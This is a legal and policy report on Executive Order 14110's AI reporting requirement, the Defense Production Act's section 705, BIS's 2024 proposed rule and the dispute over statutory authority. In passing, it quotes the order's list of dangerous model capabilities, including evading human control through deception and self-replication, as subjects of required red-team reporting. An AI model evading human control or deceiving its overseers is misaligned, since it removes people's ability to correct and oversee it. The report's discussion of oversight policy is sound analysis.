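# Can the US President Require AI Developers to Report to the Government? The Dispute over Statutory Authority

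## What did the 2023 executive order require AI developers to report?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 instructed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government on how they trained and protected those models and what their safety tests found. No act of Congress expressly provided for such reports. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct and support industry for the national defense. Trade groups, state attorneys general and members of Congress objected that the Act does not give the President this power. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting program without settling the legal question. The question arose again in October 2026, when a White House task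 force on AI declared incident reporting by AI companies "not optional" in a statement that cited no statute.

### Orders, statutes and rules

An executive order is a written directive from the President to federal agencies. Officials must follow it because they work for him, but he can impose a duty on a private company only by using a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him. Statutory authority is power that comes from an act of Congress.

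Agencies face the same limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs industrial surveys and export controls, can usually issue regulations only if a law authorizes regulations of that kind (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). For the AI reports, BIS cited section 705 of the DPA, which lets the President require information, reports and records.

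An executive order usually creates an ongoing obligation for private firms through rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. The proposed rule is not binding. After considering the comments, the agency may publish a final rule, which goes into the Code of Federal Regulations.

BIS also had a quicker way to collect information, because its existing regulations (15 C.F.R. Part 702) already require companies to answer its industrial surveys. Commerce used these surveys to question selected AI companies at once and left a permanent rule for later.

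### What section 4.2 covered

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from the owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

The order covered any developer that was building, or showed an intent to build, a potential "dual-use foundation model", its term for a large, general AI model that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. AGORA's policy archive page *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the full definition, which covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data, generally without human labels, and work across many contexts. The model must also perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological,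 radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities met the definition even if safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

Such a developer owed the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- its current and planned work on training, developing or producing these models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process;
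- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs, and so the thing a thief would want), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers behave like adversaries to find a system's flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, but that guidance did not exist yet. Until it did, a developer had to report any results it had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order covered testing "that the company has conducted", so it did not require anyone to run a test.

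The duty for computing clusters was simpler and wider. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. The owner did not have to be training a model of its own. (A separate provision, section 4.2(c), dealt with the foreign customers of cloud companies and rested on a different statute.)

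Section 4.2(a) set no deadline tied to a model's release, and it gave Commerce no power to approve a model or hold one back. It also did not list accidents or security incidents as something to report when they happened. Some accounts at the time made the reporting requirement sound like a checkpoint before release. Shepardson (2024), writing for Reuters, described a duty to share safety test results before systems reached the public. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quotes the White House adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

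### The thresholds, and what 10^26 means

The order used computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which are hard to predict before training. Section 4.2(b) directed Commerce to define technical conditions for the models and computing clusters subject to reporting, and set interim thresholds. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data center, its network ran at over 100 gigabits per second, and its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 operations per second.

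The model threshold of 10^26 is the total number of operations over the whole training run, whereas 10^20 is a speed, measured in operations per second. A January 2024 news report carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review mistakenly gave the model threshold as a number of operations "per second".

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. On paper the cluster runs at 10^20 operations a second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that the training run gets 40% of the theoretical speed:

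100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A developer with that hardware would reach the threshold for reporting a model after about a month of continuous training, or about 42 minutes if the data were mostly biological. The cluster exactly meets the order's hardware threshold, so its owner would have had to report it even if the machines stood idle. With a tenth as many chips, the same training run would take about 290 days, and the developer would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

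This threshold was high in 2023. The same news report cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that 10^26 was slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, then its most capable model. As late as September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". So the order mostly applied to models that companies were planning or training at the time. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out in the same news report that a model below such a threshold can still be dangerous.

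### The first demands, January 2024

The 90-day period ended on 28 January 2024. According to BIS's later notice in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau issued a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the department was using the DPA to make companies share their safety data whenever they trained a new large language model.

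The sources conflict slightly on the date. Shepardson reported on 29 January that Commerce still planned to send the requests "soon" and that companies would have 30 days to answer. Perhaps BIS had approved the survey on the 26th and sent it out over the following days. Either way, the administration presented the duty as already in force. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), dated 29 January, lists among completed actions the use of DPA authorities to "compel" developers to report to Commerce.

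The survey fell short of the order, which had called for information on an ongoing basis, and of Raimondo's description, which had covered every new model. Bullock describes the survey as a one-off request to selected companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the 2024 proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls it a "pilot survey". The government still needed to issue a rule to make reporting a recurring duty.

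No public report has emerged of a company refusing to answer the survey. Raimondo told Reuters that a company unwilling to comply would be "a red flag for me". BIS wrote in its September notice that it had collected information through the survey, and it made provision for companies that had already submitted complete answers, so at least some firms seem to have cooperated. The notice does not give the number of companies that received or answered the survey. Because BIS treats survey responses as confidential, a refusal or partial answer might never have become public.

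### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposal for a permanent system on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the existing survey regulations.

The system would have worked in two steps. Each quarterly notification would have covered the next six months, so a company planning to begin a large training run in August would have had to email BIS by 15 April about everything it planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete and seven days to provide any clarification BIS requested. After the run, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

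The proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and anyone else located in the United States, as well as organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. BIS's definition of a company included nonprofits and could include universities and research centers.

It also changed the thresholds.

| | Order's interim terms (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
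| General models | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run with more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |
| Cluster computing speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
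| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, with a six-month look-ahead |

In the proposed cluster test, a faster minimum network speed would have excluded some hardware that the order covered. But removing the single-site condition might have allowed machines in several buildings to count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. BIS also proposed a rule for counting operations. Chips commonly multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and the proposal counted that step as two operations, which could double the total compared with counting it as one.

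The proposed rule also covered more topics than the order. The notice lists four categories of information as required by section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but the order contains only three. The fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to risks that concern national security, appears to be BIS's own addition. BIS's questions had to address all four categories but, in the notice's words, "may not be limited to" them. Bullock, who supported the rule, remarks that this would have given BIS extremely broad and flexible powers to gather information. BIS could probably have asked about a security incident under the fourth category, although the proposal did not require developers to report incidents as they occurred.

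BIS tied these reporting requirements to defense production. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military products, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. It also said the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons. Critics disputed whether the DPA covers those purposes.

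The reporting burden would have been light by BIS's estimate. BIS believed that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and it estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total for all new respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate is hard to check because the questions did not exist yet and BIS could have added to them later. More companies could also have crossed the thresholds as the technology advanced, though BIS noted that raising the thresholds over time might limit this.

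Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected in principle to mandatory reports. Bullock, who read the published comments, reports that Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to respond, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the responses. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to restrict how it used that information. These comments are weak evidence about whether the requirement was lawful, because both companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and may have seen no reason to contest it, whatever their lawyers thought of the legal authority.

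### Revocation, and what became of the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The revocation immediately halted implementation of the safety and transparency requirements for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

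The proposed rule never took effect. In November 2024, two months before the revocation, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as not finalized. An August 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Industrial Base Surveys* part ends at section 702.6, with no section 702.7. It is less clear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, since no withdrawal notice has surfaced and an agency can simply leave a proposed rule unfinished. Either way, AI developers never came under a recurring federal duty to report under section 4.2.

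BIS had cited three sources of authority for its proposal: the DPA itself, a 2012 executive order that delegates DPA powers to the Commerce Department, and Executive Order 14110. Only the last was revoked in January 2025, and BIS has continued to seek approval for its industrial surveys. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS asked the White House budget office to extend the same survey clearance that the AI rule would have used. It expects 28,000 respondents, at an average of 11 hours per response. Part 702 still contains sections on the requirement to comply with surveys and the consequences of failing to comply.

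## What information can the government demand under the Defense Production Act?

Section 705 of the DPA lets the President demand reports, records, sworn testimony and access to premises from any person. He can do so without declaring an emergency, but only if he needs the information to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The scope of section 705 therefore depends on what the rest of the Act is for.

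### The Act's main powers

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, with seven titles, three of which are still in effect. *The Defense Production Act*, govinfo's compilation of the statute, notes that the power to condemn property ended in June 1953. Titles IV and V, which covered wage and price controls and labor disputes, had ended that April.

Title I lets the President make companies accept certain federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must first find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

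Title III lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of goods needed for national defense. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020.

Title VII contains the act's definitions and various other powers, including section 705. Another of these powers allows competing firms to make voluntary agreements with the government on defense supply. President Trump invoked it in June 2026 to address bottlenecks in munitions production, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

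None of the three titles sets safety standards for products or requires a license to sell them. But presidents have read the Act's general wording broadly. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which positioned the department to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, in Title III, which does not explicitly mention buying shares. Some members of Congress asked for more information about the legal basis. The AI reporting requirement raised the same kind of question about section 705.

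### What counts as "national defense"

In 1950 the Act's definition of national defense began with the operations of the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Congress has widened it several times since. It now covers:

- programs for military and energy production or construction;
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to a foreign nation;
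- homeland security, stockpiling and space;
- "any directly related activity";
- emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law;
- the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

Congress added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of "national defense" in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "physical or cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health. A power grid or a hospital network could qualify without any connection to the military.

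The government can therefore easily justify demanding information from an AI developer that sells models for use in weapons design, but it would have more difficulty with a developer that has no defense customers. It could argue that such a developer's models threaten critical infrastructure, or that the defense industry will come to depend on them, but either argument would require a very broad reading of the definition.

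### Section 705, phrase by phrase

The text of section 705 appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555).

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." A regulation can impose the same duty on a whole class of companies, while a subpoena is a formal demand to a particular person. "Or otherwise" covers less formal methods, such as a survey sent with a cover letter. If someone defies a subpoena, section 705 lets the President ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The section has no matching procedure for a survey, so the government would have to prosecute, seek an injunction under section 706, or follow up with a subpoena.

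The President may use any of these methods to obtain information, require a person to make reports and keep records, inspect books, premises or property, and take sworn testimony. The Act's wording does not limit him to one report per company, and it neither forbids nor expressly provides for recurring reports on a schedule. He could in principle inspect a data center, subject to the Constitution's limits on searches.

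The President can demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act and of regulations or orders under it. The phrase "in his discretion" makes it harder for a court to second-guess how much he needs to know. But he must still need the information for one of those purposes, and a general wish to understand an industry would not qualify.

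Suppose the Pentagon needs a particular chip and believes that only two factories can make it. Before the President can use Title I to put the Pentagon's orders first, or Title III to help finance a third factory, he needs to know how many chips the two factories make, how many they have in stock and who has ordered them. Those figures would clearly help him administer the Act. The results of an AI model's safety tests have a less direct connection to that work, because neither title requires the President to decide whether a product is safe. The government would have to explain which decision under the Act the results would inform, or rely on the next clause.

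**Industry studies.** In December 2003, Congress added a sentence under which the President's authority "includes" obtaining information for industry studies that assess "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". This clause best fits industrial surveys, since a study can be lawful even if no priority order or loan follows from it. But the government must be conducting a study, and the study must concern what industry can do for the national defense. A large part of the dispute over the AI reports is whether a study of a product's dangers meets that description.

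The 2003 statute that added this sentence also added critical infrastructure protection to the definition of national defense. The two provisions most useful to a defender of AI reporting are therefore much newer than the Act itself, so it is only partly accurate to call what the Commerce Department invoked a "Cold War law."

**Scope and purpose.** The President must issue regulations ensuring that, before anyone uses the information power, a "competent authority" defines the scope and purpose of the inquiry and the government confirms that no "adequate and authoritative data" are available from "any Federal or other responsible agency". An official who demanded whatever a company knew about AI risk, without first defining an inquiry, would have trouble satisfying the first condition. The second condition prevents agencies from asking companies for what the government already has. It might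 also require officials to check with state regulators, because "other responsible agency", which the section does not define, is not confined to federal bodies.

A company can usually keep its original records on its premises if it gives the government a copy that it certifies under oath. Anyone who receives a subpoena under section 705 may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

The government must keep information confidential if the President considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

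Section 705 forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential information, but it does not restrict how the government may use that information or expressly stop one agency from passing it to another. In 1953 Congress barred other agencies, except the Justice Department, from seeing unpublished information that the Office of Price Stabilization, the Korean War price-control agency, had collected under section 705. Congress deleted that restriction in 1992. A company could still argue that passing its answers to another agency counts as disclosure, but it would have to rely on the section's general wording. Given these gaps, it makes sense that OpenAI asked BIS to restrict its use of the AI reports.

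### Penalties

A person who willfully fails to comply with section 705, or with a regulation or order under it, can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The word "willfully" should protect a company that misreads a question in good faith. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. The general federal sentencing statute (18 U.S.C. 3571) probably raises the maximum to $200,000 for an organization, which would still be trivial for a large AI developer.

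An injunction is the more serious threat. Under section 706, the President can ask a court to order compliance when he believes a person has violated the Act or is about to. If he proves this, the section directs the court to grant an order, and the government does not have to post a bond. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt of court, and the penalties for contempt can be much heavier than the fine in section 705. The government would still have to show that its demand was lawful.

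### The special procedure for rules

Most federal agencies make regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which also governs how courts review them. The DPA has its own procedure in section 709 (50 U.S.C. 4559), which exempts DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking sections (5 U.S.C. 551 to 559) but restores much of what those sections require. The agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register and allow at least 30 days for public comment. It must also consider every comment and include written responses when it publishes the final regulation (FindLaw, *Public participation in rulemaking*).

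In 2024, BIS gave the public the minimum 30 days to comment on its AI proposal. If it had issued a final rule, it would have had to respond in writing to any comment that disputed its authority.

An agency can skip the initial comment period if the responsible official finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make it impracticable. The regulation can then only be temporary, and the agency must take comments before making it final. An administration could therefore impose a reporting duty within days if it could defend its claim of urgency.

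The exemption used to be much wider. According to an amendment note in the U.S. Code, before 1992 the Act exempted everything the government did under it from the APA, except for the requirements of one section. The present exemption covers only regulations, and exempts them only from sections 551 to 559. The APA's provisions on court review begin at section 701, so the exemption leaves them in place for any company thinking of suing. The procedure also does not cover survey letters sent under existing regulations, such as BIS's letters to AI companies in January 2024.

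### How BIS has used the power

BIS adopted the existing regulations, 15 C.F.R. Part 702, in 2015. They implement section 705 almost sentence by sentence, including its conditions on scope, duplication and confidentiality. They also help the government enforce its surveys, because section 705 punishes failure to obey a "rule, regulation, or order", and a company that ignores a survey is disobeying a regulation, whatever the legal status of the survey letter.

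These surveys are routine, and most ask about familiar industrial matters such as production capacity, suppliers, workforce and dependence on foreign parts. BIS's 2025 forecast works out to 308,000 hours of work for the companies involved, far more than its estimate for the AI rule.

A 2011 survey of telecommunications companies went further. According to Bloomberg News, which obtained a copy, the Commerce Department asked companies including AT&T and Verizon for a detailed account of the foreign-made hardware and software on their networks. It also asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of unauthorized electronic equipment. The government was worried about Chinese spying. The survey is perhaps the closest precedent for the AI reports, since it used section 705 to ask private technology companies about security as well as production. It is limited as a precedent because it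 created no continuing duty to report new incidents and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

During the semiconductor shortage of 2021, the Commerce Department used the power as a threat. That September, it asked chip makers and their customers for information on inventories, orders and bottlenecks. Responding was voluntary, but Secretary Raimondo warned that she could compel answers if too few companies cooperated. South Korean officials and companies objected that the questions touched on trade secrets. More than 150 companies and other organizations responded, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said it had not disclosed data specific to any customer. Commerce got much of what it wanted without using section 705 to compel answers, though the responses had some gaps.

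Commerce studied the chip industry again in January 2024, using an industrial base survey to ask more than 100 American companies how they bought and used older types of chip. The department feared dependence on Chinese suppliers. This is close to the ordinary use of the industry-studies clause, because the chips go into defense equipment and critical infrastructure, and a study of where companies buy them plainly concerns the industrial base.

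No company is publicly known to have been prosecuted for refusing a BIS survey. Companies may have complied because they accept that BIS has this power, or because complying was easier than fighting an agency that controls their export licenses. Commerce has sent these surveys for years but has seldom had to defend one.

### What the courts have decided

No known court decision considers whether section 705 authorizes a modern industrial survey, let alone a reporting requirement for AI developers.

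Any rulings on section 705 most likely date from the Korean War, when price-control officials used it to examine business records. Even a strong ruling for the government from that period would have limited value now. Congress had put price controls in the DPA itself, so an inspector who checked a seller's records against the legal maximum price was enforcing a specific provision of the Act. An official who asks for a model's safety tests has no comparable provision to enforce. A court would probably rely on the text of section 705 and the general case law on administrative subpoenas.

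### Is the Act still in force?

The DPA is a temporary statute that Congress has renewed at least 53 times since 1950. Most of its powers, including section 705, were due to end on 30 September 2025. Congress missed that deadline, and the Act lapsed for about six weeks until a spending law revived it on 12 November 2025. Bill Sponsor's *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs* (2025) gives that date for the law. Another law moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code.

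The latest extension, section 2004 of H.R. 6500, moves the power's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026), so the power was in force in October, when the White House task force made its statement about incident reporting. Government funding and several other programs also expire on 11 December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published on 29 October, predicted that Congress would pass a broad year-end package, another temporary extension, or some of both.

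None of these extensions appears to have added anything about AI. Section 2004 changes only the date. The pending DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) does mention AI, but only as one of six fields that a new government subcommittee would consider when it chose which technologies to study. The subcommittee would analyze how those technologies affect the national defense, and it would have no new power to make developers report. The bill would also:

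- extend the DPA to 30 September 2031;
- raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000;
- bar the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information;
- add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense.

A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. As of mid-August, the Senate had no companion bill.

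### Does section 705 outlive the rest of the Act?

Section 705 gives the President the power to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act expired on 11 December 2026, that wording would appear to extend the power until December 2028. But the Act's termination section (50 U.S.C. 4564) suggests that the power would end when the Act expires. It terminates Title VII, which includes section 705, on that date, except for sections 707, 708 and 721.

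The argument for section 705 surviving is that its two-year clause would otherwise have almost no effect. Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes some of its words useless, and they often let a specific provision prevail over a general one. Section 705 may not need to be on the list of exceptions because it has its own time limit.

The opposing argument is that Congress has amended the termination clause without exempting section 705. In 2003, the same statute that added the industry-studies sentence to section 705 also added section 707 to the clause's exceptions, but not section 705. Congress again made no exception for section 705 when it rewrote the clause in 2009. No known ruling resolves the conflict.

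Even if the power survives, it may be of little use for new AI reports. The government could still demand only information necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, and there would be much less to administer after the Act expires. The two extra years make most sense as time to investigate violations committed while the Act was in force. Section 706 supports that reading because it lets the government continue or begin a case after expiry over an offense committed earlier. A company that willfully ignored a survey in November 2026 could still be prosecuted in December.

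Congress can also renew the Act retroactively after a lapse. The Act lapsed in October 1990, and the law that renewed it in August 1991 took effect from the day of the lapse. Congress did the same in October 1992, after the Act had expired that March. A retroactive renewal could restore a survey's legal basis, but the Constitution bars retroactive criminal punishment. If the two-year clause does not apply, a company that refused a demand during a lapse could not later be prosecuted for refusing.

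## Did the AI reporting requirement go beyond the Defense Production Act?

Part of the requirement probably went beyond the Act. Section 705 gave the Commerce Department a reasonable basis for asking who was building the largest AI models and whether the defense industry could rely on them. It was a much weaker basis for a permanent duty to report on biological weapons tests, self-replication and any other safety topic BIS chose to ask about. No court ruled on the requirement before President Trump revoked the order, so the arguments rest on the text of the Act and on how earlier administrations used it.

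### Who took which side

On 2 February 2024, a week after BIS issued its first survey, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo. State AG Report notes that all 20 were Republicans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had asked for public comments on its tasks under the order, and the attorneys general responded by attacking the order itself. According to the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, they argued that the Act lets the President order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

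A House subcommittee considered the question on 21 March. Its chair, Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said that the use of the Act appeared to be "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the hearing transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024). Three of the four witnesses also called it overreach: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, all think tanks that favor light regulation of technology. Chilson made the fullest legal case in his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

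The fourth witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended the order, as did the Democratic members who spoke about it, but none of them argued from the text of section 705. Turner Lee said that the administration had invoked the Act "in absence of congressional action". Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, complained that Congress had passed only 31 laws that session, half of them to name post offices, and said that its inaction left a vacuum for the President to fill. Congressional inaction may explain why a president would act alone, but it does not give him statutory authority to do so.

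The government's own legal defense came late. Executive Order 14110 referred to ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" in accordance with the Act, but did not specify which section it relied on. BIS identified the section in its Federal Register notice of September 2024, almost six months after the hearing.

BIS started from the Act's statement that the international competitiveness of American industry directly affects its ability to support the national defense. BIS reasoned that military suppliers would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign rivals, so the government might have to act to ensure those models were available, secure and reliable. The government would need information to decide whether to act, so BIS concluded that it had to conduct "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry" and that section 705 let it demand reports for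 that purpose.

### Was the order about production at all?

The attorneys general wrote that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Thierer read that line to the subcommittee and said that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". Chilson argued that presidents typically use the Act to prioritize government contracts or pay for new production capacity, and that the order did neither. Instead, Chilson said, it demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contracts, and it promoted government quality standards for products that ordinary people and businesses would use.

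Representative Tim Burchett asked what materials or goods the order directed companies to produce. Chilson replied, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information." He also thought the order might reduce production, because a company could keep its models small to stay under the reporting threshold.

The White House's October 2023 announcement supports the argument that the reporting requirement went beyond the Defense Production Act. In the announcement, which Fox News quotes, the White House promised to make AI systems "safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". A product safety regulator might set the same goal, which is unrelated to whether the military can get enough AI.

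BIS responded that safety is part of supply. The military cannot use an unpredictable model where an accident could kill someone, no matter how many copies the developer can sell. On this view, a study of whether companies can supply reliable AI is a study of production. The Act's text could support this reading because it covers services and technology as well as materials.

The order also gave the government less control than its critics suggested. Commerce could not stop a model's release, so the order did not create the "gatekeeping function" that the attorneys general described. The order required companies to report the results of tests they had already run. The attorneys general overstated this duty when they wrote that companies would have to conduct tests based on federal regulations, and so did Huddleston, who told the subcommittee that developers would have to "submit to government-run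 red teaming".

The attorneys general also called the reports "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models and pressing those developers to suit the administration's politics. The worry is reasonable, because an official who knows a company's weaknesses can pressure it without using any formal power. But it concerns what officials might do with the information, and it applies to every survey BIS sends.

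Defenders of the order can also point to the Act's broad definition of "national defense," though BIS made little use of it. Its notice quotes the first sentence of the definition but omits the second, which adds emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. BIS could have used the second sentence to argue that a model able to automate attacks on a power grid concerns the national defense even if no military supplier buys it, but the agency may have thought the military argument safer.

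Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, anticipates a version of this argument. She accepts that critical infrastructure can be "cyber-based" and that some people might count advanced AI tools or model weights as infrastructure, but replies that the Act's structure and history show that it is meant to address shortages and other tangible needs. Her reply is persuasive up to a point. The definition widens the goals that a president may pursue with the Act, but he must still use the means the Act provides, such as priority orders and financing, and these don't include a general power to regulate dangerous products.

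The critics are probably right that the administration cared more about safety than about supply, but that does not settle whether the requirement went beyond the Act. The test under section 705 is whether the President needs the information to administer the Act or to study the defense industry. If he does, he may well be able to ask for it even though he has other reasons for wanting it.

### Did the reports serve any other power in the Act?

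Mehra, who wrote her brief as a second-year student at Yale Law School, concedes that the "broad language" of section 705 would give the President significant discretion to require reports from AI developers. But she argues that the information must serve the Act's purposes, because Congress tied that discretion to enforcing or administering the Act. In her view, the AI reports seemed "more oriented toward informing future regulatory frameworks". Chilson similarly argues that the government most often uses section 705 for assessments that show where it should spend Title III money to expand production, and that section 4.2 did not expand production.

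BIS relied on the industry-studies clause, and Chilson's description of the practice supports BIS's position. If an assessment shows where to spend money under Title III, it has to come before the spending. At that stage the government may not be using any other power in the Act, and it may never need to. Requiring the government to choose a subsidy before it can ask questions would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

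BIS also said the reports would help the government determine whether it needed to stimulate the development of dual-use foundation models, support particular types of model, or invest in the defense industry. Those sound like Title III decisions, although BIS did not mention Title III.

It is hard to believe that the government expected to subsidize the leading AI developers, because private money was plentiful and Mehra puts the AI market's revenue in the year after the order at more than $214 billion. The argument is stronger for some types of model. For example, commercial customers might not pay for a model that keeps working when an enemy feeds it false data, so the Pentagon might have to finance one. BIS could therefore link the reporting requirement to the Act's other powers, but only weakly.

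One of BIS's purposes for the reports had almost no link to the government's powers under the Act. BIS said the information would help the government ensure that "adequate safeguards are in place to prevent the theft or misuse" of models by foreign adversaries and others. Nothing in the Act lets the government order an AI company to install safeguards on a commercial product, although it could finance them under Title III or require them in a defense contract. If BIS wanted the reports so that it could order safeguards, it was gathering information to support a power it did not have.

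Mehra would require a "nexus", or clear connection, between what the President orders and what the statute is for. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington about an order President Clinton issued under a procurement statute. The court struck down the order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case supports a nexus test less directly than she implies. Regardless of *Reich*, the wording of section 705 requires some connection.

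Mace asked whether the same justification could be used to demand sensitive plans from firms in any emerging technology. Thierer said yes, and Chilson said that the order offered "no limiting principle". A limiting principle is hard to find in BIS's notice too. BIS reasoned that the government needed to know about AI companies because the defense industry would use AI and foreign rivals were adopting it. The same reasoning would cover batteries, gene sequencing and much office software.

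A defender of the requirement can accept this and answer that Congress wrote the power broadly. BIS already surveys thousands of companies under section 705, many of which have little to do with weapons, and Congress has kept renewing the Act. The power also only covers collecting information, and a broad power to collect confidential information is easier to justify than an equally broad power to tell companies what to make.

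### No war, no shortage and no end date

The critics' main public argument was that there was no emergency. Mace said that the Act gives the President extraordinary powers "in time of war or national emergency", but that the country was not at war. She added that AI was here to stay, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who had worked with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* that "there's not a national emergency". Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the foundation linked to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, said that emergency powers "are meant to be temporary" and that the administration's end game was unclear.

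Chilson added that nothing was in short supply, since the United States led the world in AI and, according to the order itself, capabilities were advancing rapidly. At the hearing he said the White House seemed, if anything, worried about an oversupply.

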